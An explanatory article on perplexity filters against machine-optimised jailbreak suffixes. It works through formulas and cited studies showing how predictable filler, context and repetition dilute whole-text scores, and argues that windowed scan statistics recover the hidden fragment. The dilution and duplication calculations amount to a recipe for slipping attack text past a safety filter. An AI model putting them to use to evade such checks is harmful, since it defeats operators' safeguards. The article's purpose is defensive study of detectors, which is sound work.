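# How predictable padding hides anomalous text from perplexity checks, and whether local scores find it

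## What does a perplexity check measure?

A perplexity check measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and flags the text if it is too improbable. Operators of chatbots and similar systems can run it on each incoming message before the main model answers. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, and the check targets those in which a program wrote part of the message. That part often looks like gibberish. Language models assign gibberish a much lower probability than ordinary prose, so a calculation that takes little compute can often separate the two.

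Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a short strange fragment can pass the check if enough predictable text surrounds it. Researchers have tried to fix this by scoring smaller pieces, down to single tokens, or by keeping a running total of the improbability. Judging these fixes requires knowing exactly what the original score is.

### From probabilities to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. Scoring a text means looking up the probability the model gave to each token in the text. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability one half has 0.69, and one with probability one in a million has 13.8.

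Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal. For n scored tokens with surprisals s₁ to sₙ:

perplexity = exp[(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n]

Take the sentence "The train leaves at noon." with invented probabilities. The first token has nothing before it, so the calculation leaves it out.

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| train | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| leaves | 0.05 | 3.00 |
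| at | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| noon | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The mean is 2.59 nats and the perplexity is 13.3. If "cardigan" replaces "noon" with a probability of one in a million and the other numbers stay the same, the mean rises to 4.57 nats and the perplexity to 96.

These numbers can be read as a count of choices. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a language with three colour words. If a model gives each word a probability of one third, any text in that language has a perplexity of exactly 3. If the model instead gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, a text of four reds and one blue has a perplexity of 1.89. A perplexity of 13.3 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

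The scoring model, which supplies the probabilities, need not be the model being protected. A small, old model can screen messages for a large, new one. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. In the same chapter, three simple models trained on the same newspaper text give one test set perplexities of 962, 170 and 109, though according to the chapter such figures are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. Perplexity also depends on how the text is divided. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for programmers, gives an example using GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that can process 1,024 tokens at once. Cutting a long text into separate blocks of that size gives a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the blocks by half, so that most tokens have more text before them, lowers it to 16.44.

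### Why optimised strings score high

An optimiser here is a program that searches for tokens to attach to a request so that the target model becomes more likely to comply. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Its objective measures only how probable the desired response is, so it does not reward a token for following naturally from the one before.

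Fluent text is a tiny part of what such a search can reach, because a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens and only a few are plausible at any given point in a sentence. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have an expected surprisal of at least 10.8 nats each (the natural logarithm of 50,000) under any model. This bound does not strictly apply to optimised strings, which are not random draws, but a search that ignores fluency is unlikely to end up near ordinary prose. It typically produces a string of pieces from unrelated words, with stray punctuation and no grammar.

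An attacker can also optimise for fluency. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this by adding a perplexity term to GCG's objective and raising its weight step by step. The success rate soon fell below that of the same harmful requests with no attack attached. The optimiser could not produce text that was both fluent and effective as an attack. This result covers only one optimiser, and later attack methods pursue both goals with some success.

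### The detector of 2023

Researchers began using perplexity checks in language-model security in the months after GCG appeared. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used the published GCG code to generate 1,407 attack prompts and scored them with GPT-2. For comparison, they also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections, which included conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests about program code.

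Nearly 90 per cent of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200. Some irrelevant ones still contained the optimiser's starting placeholder, a row of identical punctuation marks. These scored below 18 because a repeated symbol is very easy to predict, even though it carries no meaning.

To turn the scores into a detector, Alon and Kamfonas looked for the threshold with the best F2 score. F2 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags) and gives recall more weight. The best threshold was 997. On held-out test data, F2 was 87.2 per cent with a threshold of 1,000 and 83.3 per cent with a threshold of 400.

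The problem was false positives. Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many were single words or short phrases that made sense only as replies in a conversation. Others contained languages other than English, mathematics, code, spelling mistakes or odd symbols. Messages such as "yes" and "continue" produced no perplexity value, probably because a single-token message leaves nothing to average.

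Alon and Kamfonas therefore added a second feature, the number of tokens. The attacks were fairly long because each contained a full request plus a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexities were very short. They trained LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on both features. F2 on the test set rose to 94.2 per cent, and the classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks. (Alon and Kamfonas write that every miss was a human-written prompt, but their results table also lists four machine-made ones.) It is less clear how far the gain from length carries over, because all the attacks came from one program in its default configuration, and an attack of a different length would fall elsewhere on the plot.

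Alon and Kamfonas reported that their detector missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. People write jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, which have ordinary perplexity. Three years later, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The audit classes this as a failure of deployment, not design, which seems right because a perplexity check is designed to find improbable text, and fluent attacks aren't improbable.

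### Unconstrained search in 2026

The perplexity signal is still present when an optimiser ignores fluency. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, studied an extreme case in which the whole input is an optimised string of 100 tokens, with no readable request. They call the search for such strings "junking" and present it as a way to diagnose models, not as a realistic threat. The objective again contains no fluency term.

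They ran the search against four models of about seven billion parameters each, from the LLaMA 2, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, and computed each string's perplexity under the model it targeted. For natural text they used 3,000 conversations with GPT-4. On all four models, the junk strings had much higher perplexity than natural text of similar length, and the distributions of log-perplexity (the mean surprisal) were clearly separate. The strings that worked best as attacks were no closer to natural text than the rest.

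Rando and Vaiter add that the gap is larger than the one Alon and Kamfonas found for suffixes. That comparison is rough because the two studies used different scoring models. A larger gap is also to be expected, since a junk string comes with no readable request to lower the average. In addition, the natural text included GPT-4's answers as well as the users' questions, which probably made it more predictable than user messages alone. Neither point casts doubt on the separation itself. But the models are small and from earlier generations, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap would be on a current one.

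### Setting the threshold and reading the results

A perplexity check needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The usual method is to collect harmless messages like those the system will receive, score them, and set the threshold high in the resulting distribution. For example, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), a paper on attacks, used the first message from each of 5,000 real chatbot conversations. It set a separate threshold for each scoring model at the 90th percentile, so each threshold rejects one in ten of the harmless messages used to set it. The thresholds were 245 for Mistral-7B, 304 for LLaMA-3-70B, 378 for LLaMA-3-8B and 536 for Qwen2.5-7B.

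A threshold fitted to one collection of text may behave differently on another. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity in a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filter would flag none of them unless an optimiser had altered them. When they ran the same filter on everyday instructions, it flagged 6.3 per cent on average, ranging from 2.7 to 11.1 per cent depending on the scoring model.

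*Prefix Probing* (2025) uses the Alon and Kamfonas check as a baseline without calibrating it, and fixes the threshold at 50, a twentieth of the original value. NVIDIA's guardrail software for chatbots sets a threshold from attack prompts instead. According to the software's documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, one rule scores the beginning and end of a message with a version of GPT-2 and uses a threshold of 1,845.65, the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. The rule detects 49 of those 50 prompts, but that follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold. The false positive rate of 0.04 per cent on a separate set of harmless prompts is more informative, though NVIDIA warns that the rate will be significantly higher for code and for languages other than English.

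The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags. Most traffic is harmless, so even a modest rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 10 per cent. It flags 90 attacks and 990 harmless messages, so more than nine out of ten alarms are false.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it depends on the mix of texts in the test. If half of them are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.70 on such a set shows little improvement over flagging everything. F1 also depends on the threshold, and tuning the threshold on the test data inflates the score. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) guard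 against this by dividing their data into five parts, tuning the threshold for F1 on four and measuring on the fifth, in rotation. They caution that a change in harmless traffic after calibration could still degrade the detector.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC summarises all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so a good value does not guarantee good detection at a false positive rate users would accept. It also depends on which harmless texts are in the test. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts to match the perplexities of fluent attacks, whole-text perplexity ranked the two groups no better than chance.

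### Where the surprise lies

Perplexity is computed from the average surprisal per token, which makes texts of different lengths comparable. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token added, and a filter on raw probability would flag every long message.

The division also discards information. Consider two texts of ten scored tokens each. In the first, every token has a surprisal of 2 nats, a probability of about one in seven. In the second, nine tokens have a surprisal of 1 nat and the tenth has 11 nats, a probability of about one in 60,000. Both texts have a mean of 2 nats and a perplexity of 7.4, so no threshold on perplexity can tell them apart. The position of the improbable token doesn't affect the mean either.

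## Why does predictable text hide a strange fragment, and how large is the effect?

Perplexity depends only on the mean surprisal of a message's tokens, so adding predictable tokens lowers it, even if they are unrelated to the strange fragment.

Filler here means any predictable text around a fragment, whether an attacker added it or it is just the rest of the email or web page. Dilution is the drop in the score caused by averaging the fragment with the filler, and the arithmetic is the same in either case.

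### The mixture formula

Suppose a text contains k fragment tokens with a mean surprisal of a nats, and m filler tokens with a mean surprisal of b nats. The total surprisal is ka + mb, and the text has k + m tokens, so:

mean surprisal = (ka + mb) / (k + m)

The check flags the text if this mean is above a threshold T. (A threshold on the mean surprisal is equivalent to one on perplexity.) Setting the mean equal to T and solving for m gives the amount of filler at which the score falls to the threshold:

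m = k(a − T) / (T − b)

This holds whenever T lies between b and a. The numerator is the fragment's total surprisal above what the threshold allows. The denominator is how far each filler token's surprisal is below the threshold, which is how much of the excess that token offsets.

Suppose a fragment of 20 tokens has a mean surprisal of 9 nats, the filler has a mean of 3 nats, and the threshold is 4.5 nats. These numbers are invented but realistic. The GCG code that Alon and Kamfonas ran starts with a default suffix of 20 symbols. Nine nats is a little below 10.8, the minimum that random tokens would average. Three nats corresponds to a perplexity of 20, which is about what *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a paper on attacks against document-search systems, measured for ordinary financial texts.

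The fragment's 20 tokens exceed the threshold by 4.5 nats each, or 90 nats in total. Each filler token offsets 1.5 nats, so 60 filler tokens, the length of a short paragraph, lower the text's perplexity from about 8,100 to the threshold of 90.

| Filler tokens | Mean surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 8,103 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 403 |
| 60 | 4.50 | 90 |
| 180 | 3.60 | 37 |
| 480 | 3.24 | 26 |
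| 1,980 | 3.06 | 21 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal, so it falls much faster than the mean does. Halving the mean, for example, reduces the perplexity to its square root. Most of the drop therefore comes from the first few dozen filler tokens. After that, the score slowly approaches 20, the perplexity of the filler itself, and never goes below it.

A stricter threshold makes dilution harder. At 3.5 nats (a perplexity of 33), hiding the fragment would take 220 filler tokens instead of 60, but a threshold that close to the level of ordinary prose would also flag a great deal of it. Thresholds that researchers have calibrated on real messages tend to be looser. The lowest of the four in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* is a perplexity of 245 (5.5 nats), and 28 filler tokens are enough to get under it in the running example.

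The formula also holds for 20 strange tokens scattered through a text, but whether the tokens are scattered or adjacent matters a lot for detectors that look at one stretch of text at a time.

### Adjusting the threshold for length

Averages over long texts are less noisy than averages over short ones, just as the average of a thousand dice rolls is usually closer to 3.5 than the average of ten. An operator might try to use this by setting a lower threshold for longer texts, so that a mean of 4 nats would be suspicious in a 2,000-token document but not in a 20-token message.

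Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, trained on perplexity and length, can learn such a threshold. But its advantage over perplexity alone probably came from very short harmless messages, not from long texts that contain a short strange fragment.

As a text gets longer, the fragment's effect on the mean shrinks faster than the random noise does. In a text of n tokens, the fragment in the running example raises the mean by 20 × (9 − 3) / n, or 120/n nats, while the noise in the mean shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Doubling the length halves the effect but reduces the noise by only about 30 per cent, so the fragment becomes harder to see even if the operator allows for length perfectly.

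Differences between documents make a strange fragment even harder to detect. A legal contract, a recipe and a page of medical notes have different typical surprisals. With more tokens, we can measure each document's predictability more precisely, but the differences between documents remain.

The next table shows the size of both problems, using two invented figures: a standard deviation of 3 nats for the surprisals of single tokens in ordinary text, and 0.5 nats for the typical surprisals of documents across genres and topics. It also assumes that token surprisals vary independently. The last two columns give the AUROC for texts of equal length, assuming normally distributed scores, so adjusting the threshold for length would not improve these results.

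| Length of text (tokens) | Rise due to the fragment (nats) | Noise in the mean (nats) | AUROC without genre differences | AUROC with genre differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.50 | 0.34 | above 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

In a text of 2,000 tokens, the fragment moves the mean by 0.06 nats, far less than the assumed spread of 0.5 nats between documents. The resulting AUROC of 0.53 is close to chance. An operator who knew every document's genre and had a separate threshold for each genre could get closer to 0.74, but that is still poor, and many real documents mix genres.

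A better scoring model would not change this much. It would assign lower surprisal to the filler, which would widen the gap between filler and fragment. But if the filler's mean surprisal fell from 3 nats to 2, the fragment would still raise the mean of a 2,000-token text by only 0.07 nats.

### How much ordinary documents differ

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* provides real measurements to compare with the assumed spread of 0.5 nats. It tested whether perplexity, computed with Llama-2-7B (a Meta model from 2023), could separate planted documents from clean ones in three collections used by retrieval systems. These systems search a collection for documents that match a question, and many chatbots pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer.

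In FiQA, the collection of financial texts, 488 clean passages had a mean perplexity of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9. If the perplexities follow a lognormal distribution, mean surprisal has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats. Some of this variation is noise, because the passages are short samples of text. But they all come from one subject area, and a chatbot that also receives code, poetry and several languages will see more variation. A standard deviation of half a nat therefore looks like a reasonable assumption, and perhaps a low one.

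These detection results show how well perplexity picks up a weak signal in a varied collection. They do not measure dilution, because the planted documents were fluent. On NQ, a set of general-knowledge passages, the AUROC was 0.548, which *Beyond Explicit Refusals* attributes to natural variation in the text. On FiQA it was 0.197, so a random clean passage had a higher perplexity than a random planted one about four times out of five.

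On the third collection, HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.760 although the mean perplexities were almost identical, at 13.3 for clean passages and 13.1 for planted ones. A few clean passages with very high perplexities probably pulled up the clean average. Studies that compare only average perplexities can mislead, because a few unusual documents can move an average without changing how well a detector ranks the rest.

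Because some kinds of harmless text have high perplexity, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also built a stress test in which the harmless prompts had higher perplexity than the attacks. No upper threshold on whole-text perplexity can work there, with or without a correction for length.

### Short insertions in large collections

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, measured how short optimised insertions change the perplexity of real documents. Their attack adds ten tokens to a document so that retrieval systems stop finding it. They tested it on four collections, covering economics, psychology, biology and robotics, with about 50,000 to 62,000 documents in each.

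The insertion raised the perplexity of every document, but few of the altered documents stood out from the original collection as a whole. Depending on the collection, between 2.7 and 11.4 per cent had a higher perplexity than the 100th-highest original document, and none exceeded the highest. Li and colleagues conclude that perplexity detection is not effective against their attack.

That conclusion depends heavily on the cut-off. The threshold was the score of the 100th-highest document out of 50,000, which is extremely strict, with a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent. Altered documents scored that high between 17 and 65 times as often as unaltered ones, so whole-text perplexity contained a signal, though a weak one. A looser threshold would have caught more altered documents but also raised more false alarms, and it would be useful to know how many more.

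Li and colleagues attribute the small rise in perplexity to the length of the documents. In one example they show, the insertion follows some 7,000 characters of text, or perhaps 1,800 tokens. With the surprisals from the running example, ten strange tokens would raise the perplexity of such a document by only about 3 per cent, which fits their explanation.

However, documents in these collections are short, averaging between 84 and 121 tokens or words. In a document of 120 tokens, the same insertion would raise the perplexity by almost 60 per cent. The assumptions behind the second table then predict that about 2 per cent of altered documents would exceed a cut-off as strict as this one, and about 30 per cent would exceed a cut-off with a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The observed rates of 2.7 to 11.4 per cent are near the first figure, though somewhat higher. Natural variation and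 a very strict cut-off are therefore enough to explain the result without long documents, although the documents that Li and colleagues altered may have been longer than average.

Because every document's perplexity went up in the test, a site that keeps old versions of its pages could look for anomalous text by comparing the score before and after each edit. This removes the differences between documents. However, the test did not include harmless edits, and many of those would raise the perplexity too. For an edit that only adds text, the site could also compute a local score for the addition, using the existing page as context.

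### The effect of context

Longer texts tend to have lower perplexities both because of dilution and because later tokens, with more text before them, are easier to predict. The first words of a message could be about almost anything. By the third paragraph, the topic, the style and many of the names are established, so the model predicts better.

This happens in ordinary text with no fragment in it. It helps explain why the shortest harmless messages in Alon and Kamfonas's data have extreme scores, because they consist entirely of tokens with little or no context.

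In their plots of perplexity against length, longer attack prompts also tend to have lower perplexities. The mixture formula produces the same pattern without assuming any special property of optimised text. If every prompt ends in the same kind of 20-token suffix and only the length of the readable request varies, the suffix makes up a smaller share of the longer prompts. With the numbers from the running example, perplexity falls from about 1,100 for a 10-token request to 403 for 20 tokens and 148 for 40 tokens, although no token becomes easier to predict.

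Dilution changes only the average surprisal, while additional context changes the surprisals of individual tokens. Whole-text scores cannot separate the two effects, but a researcher with access to the individual surprisals can score the same fragment with and without the surrounding text and check whether its surprisals change.

The scores of the fragment's own tokens may not change much. A string that an optimiser chose without regard to fluency does not follow from the text before it, so adding more of that text does little to help a model predict it. Context could even make the fragment more surprising, because a model gives less probability to out-of-place text when the rest of the document is predictable. Filler after the fragment cannot affect its scores, since the model scores each token using only what precedes it.

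In Hugging Face's GPT-2 example, which uses ordinary text, overlapping the blocks to give tokens more context lowered the mean surprisal by 0.17 nats. This is much smaller than the drop of 4.5 nats that 60 filler tokens cause in the running example, but it is almost three times as much as the fragment raises the mean in a text of 2,000 tokens. At that length, changing how the operator divides the text into blocks can affect the mean more than an attack does.

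### The effect of repetition

Repeated text lowers perplexity in yet another way. Once a passage has appeared, a language model can predict a second copy by reproducing the first, as easily for gibberish as for prose.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in attacks on retrieval systems that combine a short optimised string with readable instructions. It used GPT-2 to score 100 of these malicious documents and 100 clean documents from FiQA. The clean documents averaged a perplexity of 46.6 and the malicious ones 154.1. Duplicating the malicious content once lowered its average to 14.4, and further repetition lowered it more.

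These numbers fit the idea that the second copy costs almost nothing. If it had a surprisal of exactly zero, duplication would halve the mean surprisal and take the square root of the perplexity, giving 12.4. The measured 14.4 implies that tokens in the second copy had a surprisal of roughly 0.3 nats each, compared with about 5 nats in the first copy. (This is only an estimate, because it treats the averages over 100 documents as if they came from one typical document.)

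Repetition took the malicious documents to less than a third of the perplexity of normal text in this collection, which was 46.6. Ordinary filler could not have done this, because it can only bring a score down towards the level of normal text, not below it. Repetition also needs less text. In the running example, 22 tokens at 0.3 nats each would bring the score down to the threshold, compared with 60 tokens of ordinary filler.

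Flagging unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high perplexity would affect plenty of legitimate text, because forms, logs and standard legal wording are highly predictable. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* considers flagging low perplexity on FiQA, where the planted documents scored below the clean ones, but rejects the idea because it would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. Searching directly for repeated passages would be a more specific test than setting a lower limit on perplexity.

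Chang and colleagues call perplexity filtering fundamentally flawed because of this result. That is fair for the score they tested, an average over the whole document. But their comparison covers only one collection and one scoring model from 2019, and average perplexities do not give a detection rate at any particular false positive rate. Clean FiQA texts averaged 46.6 under GPT-2 in their study but only 20.1 under Llama-2-7B in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. That is a gap of more than 0.8 nats, although the two studies used different samples. The copying effect is less likely to disappear with a newer model, since better models are generally better at continuing a pattern they have already seen.

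In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in perplexity with prompts for models that accept both images and text. Repeating the readable part of the prompt reduced the perplexity of their optimised prompts from 864.98 to 48.62. Attacks in more readable language had perplexities between 25 and 41 in the same test. They took the technique from earlier attack research, so this weakness was known well before 2026.

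With the perplexity filter in place, the success rate of the attack rose from 12.7 to 45.9 per cent after the repetition. An attack counts as successful only if it passes the filter and produces the intended response from the model, so the failures may include prompts that passed the filter but did not influence the model. Zeng and colleagues add that perplexity filters have an unacceptably high false positive rate, but they cite other work for this rather than measuring it themselves.

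### What repetition leaves in place

Chang and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all show that an average over the whole text can miss a fragment. None of them reports a windowed score, which computes perplexity over short stretches of the text and keeps the highest value. Their studies leave open whether scoring smaller pieces would also miss the fragment.

Repeating a fragment makes the second copy predictable but not the first, because the scoring model reads from left to right and scores the first copy before it has seen the second. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the first copy of the malicious content must therefore still have had an average perplexity of about 154, provided that nothing came before it. The whole-document score of 14.4 averages that copy with a second one that was almost entirely predictable.

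The case in *GhostPrompt* is slightly different, because the repeated part is readable text and the optimised part appears only once. The optimised tokens have no earlier copy, so they should keep most or all of their surprisal, but the repetition surrounds them with more predictable text.

Whether a detector can use this depends partly on how it handles long inputs. If the operator cuts off the beginning of texts that are too long for the scoring model, the first copy of a repeated fragment may be lost. Splitting the text into separate blocks keeps that copy. It also helps the detector, because a copy in a new block becomes surprising again when the model scores it without the earlier one as context.

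The figure of 154 is an average over readable instructions as well as the optimised string, so a shorter stretch around the string alone would probably score higher. But short stretches of harmless text, such as a name, a line of code or a quotation in another language, can also score far above the average of the documents they come from. A local score that finds the fragment will also flag some of these, so the threshold has to be high enough to exclude most of them.

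## What does scoring the text in windows recover?

Windowed perplexity is the perplexity of the most improbable short stretch of a text. The scoring model first gives every token a surprisal, exactly as it does for whole-text perplexity. The detector then divides the text into windows of w consecutive tokens, averages the surprisals within each window, and keeps the highest average:

windowed perplexity = maxⱼ exp[(sⱼ + sⱼ₊₁ + … + sₑ) / w], with e = j + w − 1

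Here j is the position of a window's first token and e is the position of its last. If a single window covers the whole text, the formula gives whole-text perplexity.

In the running example, a 20-token fragment averages 9 nats per token and the filler around it averages 3. A 10-token window inside the fragment has a mean of 9 nats and a perplexity of about 8,100. Adding filler doesn't change this window's score, because the filler falls into other windows. The whole-text perplexity drops to 90 with 60 tokens of filler and to 21 with 1,980. Repeating the fragment doesn't help hide it either.

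Filler's one remaining effect is to add windows, any of which may score high by chance, as may the windows of a long harmless document. If, as before, the surprisals of single tokens in ordinary text have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average of ten tokens has a standard deviation of 0.95 nats. About 11 of the 200 windows in a harmless 2,000-token text would then exceed the running example's threshold of 4.5 nats. An operator who switches from whole-text to windowed scoring therefore needs a higher threshold.

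### Window length and alignment

A window much longer than the fragment again dilutes the fragment's high scores. A 40-token window that contains the whole 20-token fragment has a mean of 6 nats, while a 200-token window that contains it has a mean of 3.6. Very short windows are noisy, because a single unusual word can dominate an average of two or three tokens.

The operator must also decide where the windows begin. The simplest design cuts the text into non-overlapping windows, but a fragment may then straddle a boundary. If a 10-token fragment starts halfway through a 10-token window, each of the two windows it touches contains five tokens at 9 nats and five at 3. Both windows then average 6 nats instead of 9, which gives a perplexity of 403 instead of 8,100.

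An even split is the worst case. Averaged over the ten possible starting positions, the higher-scoring of the two windows has a mean of 7.5 nats, and only one position in ten gives the full 9. Fragments of at least 2w − 1 tokens avoid this problem because they always fill one window completely. For 10-token windows that length is 19, so the 20-token fragment in the running example is just long enough.

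Moving the window one token at a time removes the alignment loss for shorter fragments too. This takes little computation, because the surprisals already exist and the detector only adds one number to a running sum and subtracts another at each step. A 2,000-token text then has 1,991 windows instead of 200. As a compromise, moving the window five tokens at a time gives 399 windows. At least eight of the ten fragment tokens then fall into one window, which averages 7.8 nats or more.

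The next table compares three designs using the surprisals from the running example. Each entry is the mean surprisal, in nats, of the highest-scoring window, ignoring noise.

| Length of fragment (tokens) | Separate windows of 10, worst position | Window of 10, moved one token at a time | Window of 3, moved one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
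| 5 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 9.0 |

The window of 3 looks best here only because the table leaves out noise, which also raises the highest score in harmless text.

### Scoring with or without the preceding text

The surprisals in the formula come from one pass over the whole text, so each token has everything before it as context. A detector can instead run the scoring model on each window separately.

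Scoring each window in isolation makes every copy of a repeated fragment surprising and prevents filler from influencing the fragment's score through context. But the first few tokens of each window then have almost no context, which raises the scores of harmless windows too, so the threshold must be higher. Isolation also takes more compute when windows overlap, since the scoring model has to run once per window instead of once per text.

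Scoring with context seems the better default, because the maximum already preserves the first copy of a repeated fragment. Long documents are an exception, since they may not fit into the scoring model at once. For these, the overlapping blocks in Hugging Face's GPT-2 example are a reasonable solution because they don't require a separate run for each window.

### How weak a fragment can windows find?

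A simple noise model lets us compare the two scores. Suppose the surprisals of ordinary tokens are independent and normally distributed around a known mean, with standard deviation σ. Somewhere in a text of n tokens, a fragment of k tokens has a mean higher by δ. A score's signal is the rise that the fragment causes in it, divided by the score's standard deviation in harmless text.

For the whole-text mean, the rise is kδ/n and the standard deviation is σ/√n:

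whole-text signal = kδ / (σ√n)

A window that matches the fragment exactly rises by the full δ, and its standard deviation is σ/√k:

matched-window signal = δ√k / σ

The window's signal doesn't depend on n. However, the detector takes the highest score among many windows, so the signal has to stand out from the highest window score in a harmless text, not just a typical one. With n/k separate windows, that highest score is about √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations above the mean.

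With n = 2,000, k = 20, δ = 6 and σ = 3, the whole-text signal is 0.9. The matched-window signal is 8.9, above the bar of 3.0. The next table varies the text length and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Length of text (tokens) | Whole-text signal | Matched-window signal | Bar for the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| 200,000 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 4.3 |

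Making the text a thousand times longer only doubles the bar but cuts the whole-text signal to about a thirtieth. At 2,000 tokens, the matched window reaches the bar if the fragment's mean is about 2 nats above the filler's. The difference would have to exceed 13 nats for the whole-text signal to reach even 2.

The same formula gives the noise that the table of designs leaves out. In a harmless text of 2,000 tokens, the highest 10-token window should have a mean of about 6.1 nats, and the highest 3-token window about 9.2. A 3-token fragment at 9 nats would therefore be missed more often than not, even with a window of exactly the right length. Longer fragments are easier to detect because they contain several 3-token windows, one of which is likely to score above 9. The alignment loss also looks more serious against this noise. A 10-token fragment split equally between two non-overlapping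 windows scores 6.0 nats, about the same as the harmless maximum, while a moving window would have put it almost 3 nats above that maximum.

### The statistics behind the comparison

Statisticians call the highest value over many windows a scan statistic and have studied it for decades in connection with disease clusters, genetic sequences and images. In *Near-Optimal Detection of Geometric Objects by Fast Multiscale Methods*, Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo (2005) studied the case relevant here, a stretch of unknown position and length with a raised mean in normally distributed noise. They proved that, when n is large, scanning all possible stretches reliably finds a signal slightly above √(2 ln n), and that no method can reliably find every kind of stretch if the signal is slightly below that level.

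A text of 2,000 tokens contains about two million stretches, but most overlap heavily with others and have nearly the same average. The maximum therefore behaves as if there were only about n = 2,000 independent stretches. This makes the threshold √(2 ln n), or 3.9, much lower than the full count suggests. Not knowing the fragment's length thus raises the threshold from 3.0 to 3.9, which matters little for a signal of 8.9.

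Overlap also explains why moving the window one token at a time adds few false alarms. Walther and Perry (2020) note in *Calibrating the scan statistic* that the maximum over all overlapping windows of length w stays near √(2 ln(n/w)), the value for separate windows, because each overlapping window correlates strongly with the separate windows it touches.

These formulas are approximations for very long sequences, and an operator shouldn't use them as thresholds. In the running example, a threshold set at the bar of 3.0 would flag about 11 per cent of harmless texts if the detector used 100 separate windows, and lowering that to 1 per cent would take a threshold of 3.7. Overlapping windows would need a somewhat higher threshold. For a scan over all lengths, Walther and Perry report a critical value of 4.14 for 1,000 observations, where √(2 ln n) gives 3.72. They also show that asymptotic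 theory can't be used to distinguish a good threshold from a needlessly high one, and they recommend checking performance by simulation at the actual sequence length.

When a scan uses several window lengths, the shortest windows produce the most extreme values, so a common threshold makes longer fragments harder to detect than necessary. Walther and Perry describe a remedy, the blocked scan, which groups windows of similar length and gives each group its own share of the permitted false positives. It requires only a known distribution of harmless scores, which need not be normal and which an operator could estimate from harmless messages.

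### Where real text departs from the model

Surprisals in real text are not independent, because difficult passages such as lists of names, formulas or quotations in another language produce runs of high values. Enikeeva, Munk and colleagues (2019), in *Bump detection in the presence of dependency*, calculated how such dependence affects detection when the noise is normal and the length of the raised stretch is known. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.7, the raised stretch has to be 2.38 times as high as in independent noise to be detected.

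That correlation is illustrative, not measured from text. In the running example, it would raise the threshold from 3.0 to about 7.2, so a signal of 8.9 would still exceed it, but by a much smaller margin. The noise in the whole-text mean grows by the same factor, so its signal relative to noise falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Dependence weakens both scores, but the window score remains the stronger one.

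Window scores are less affected by differences between documents, which were the larger problem for whole-text scores. The fragment raises a window's score by 6 nats, much more than the assumed difference of 0.5 nats between documents.

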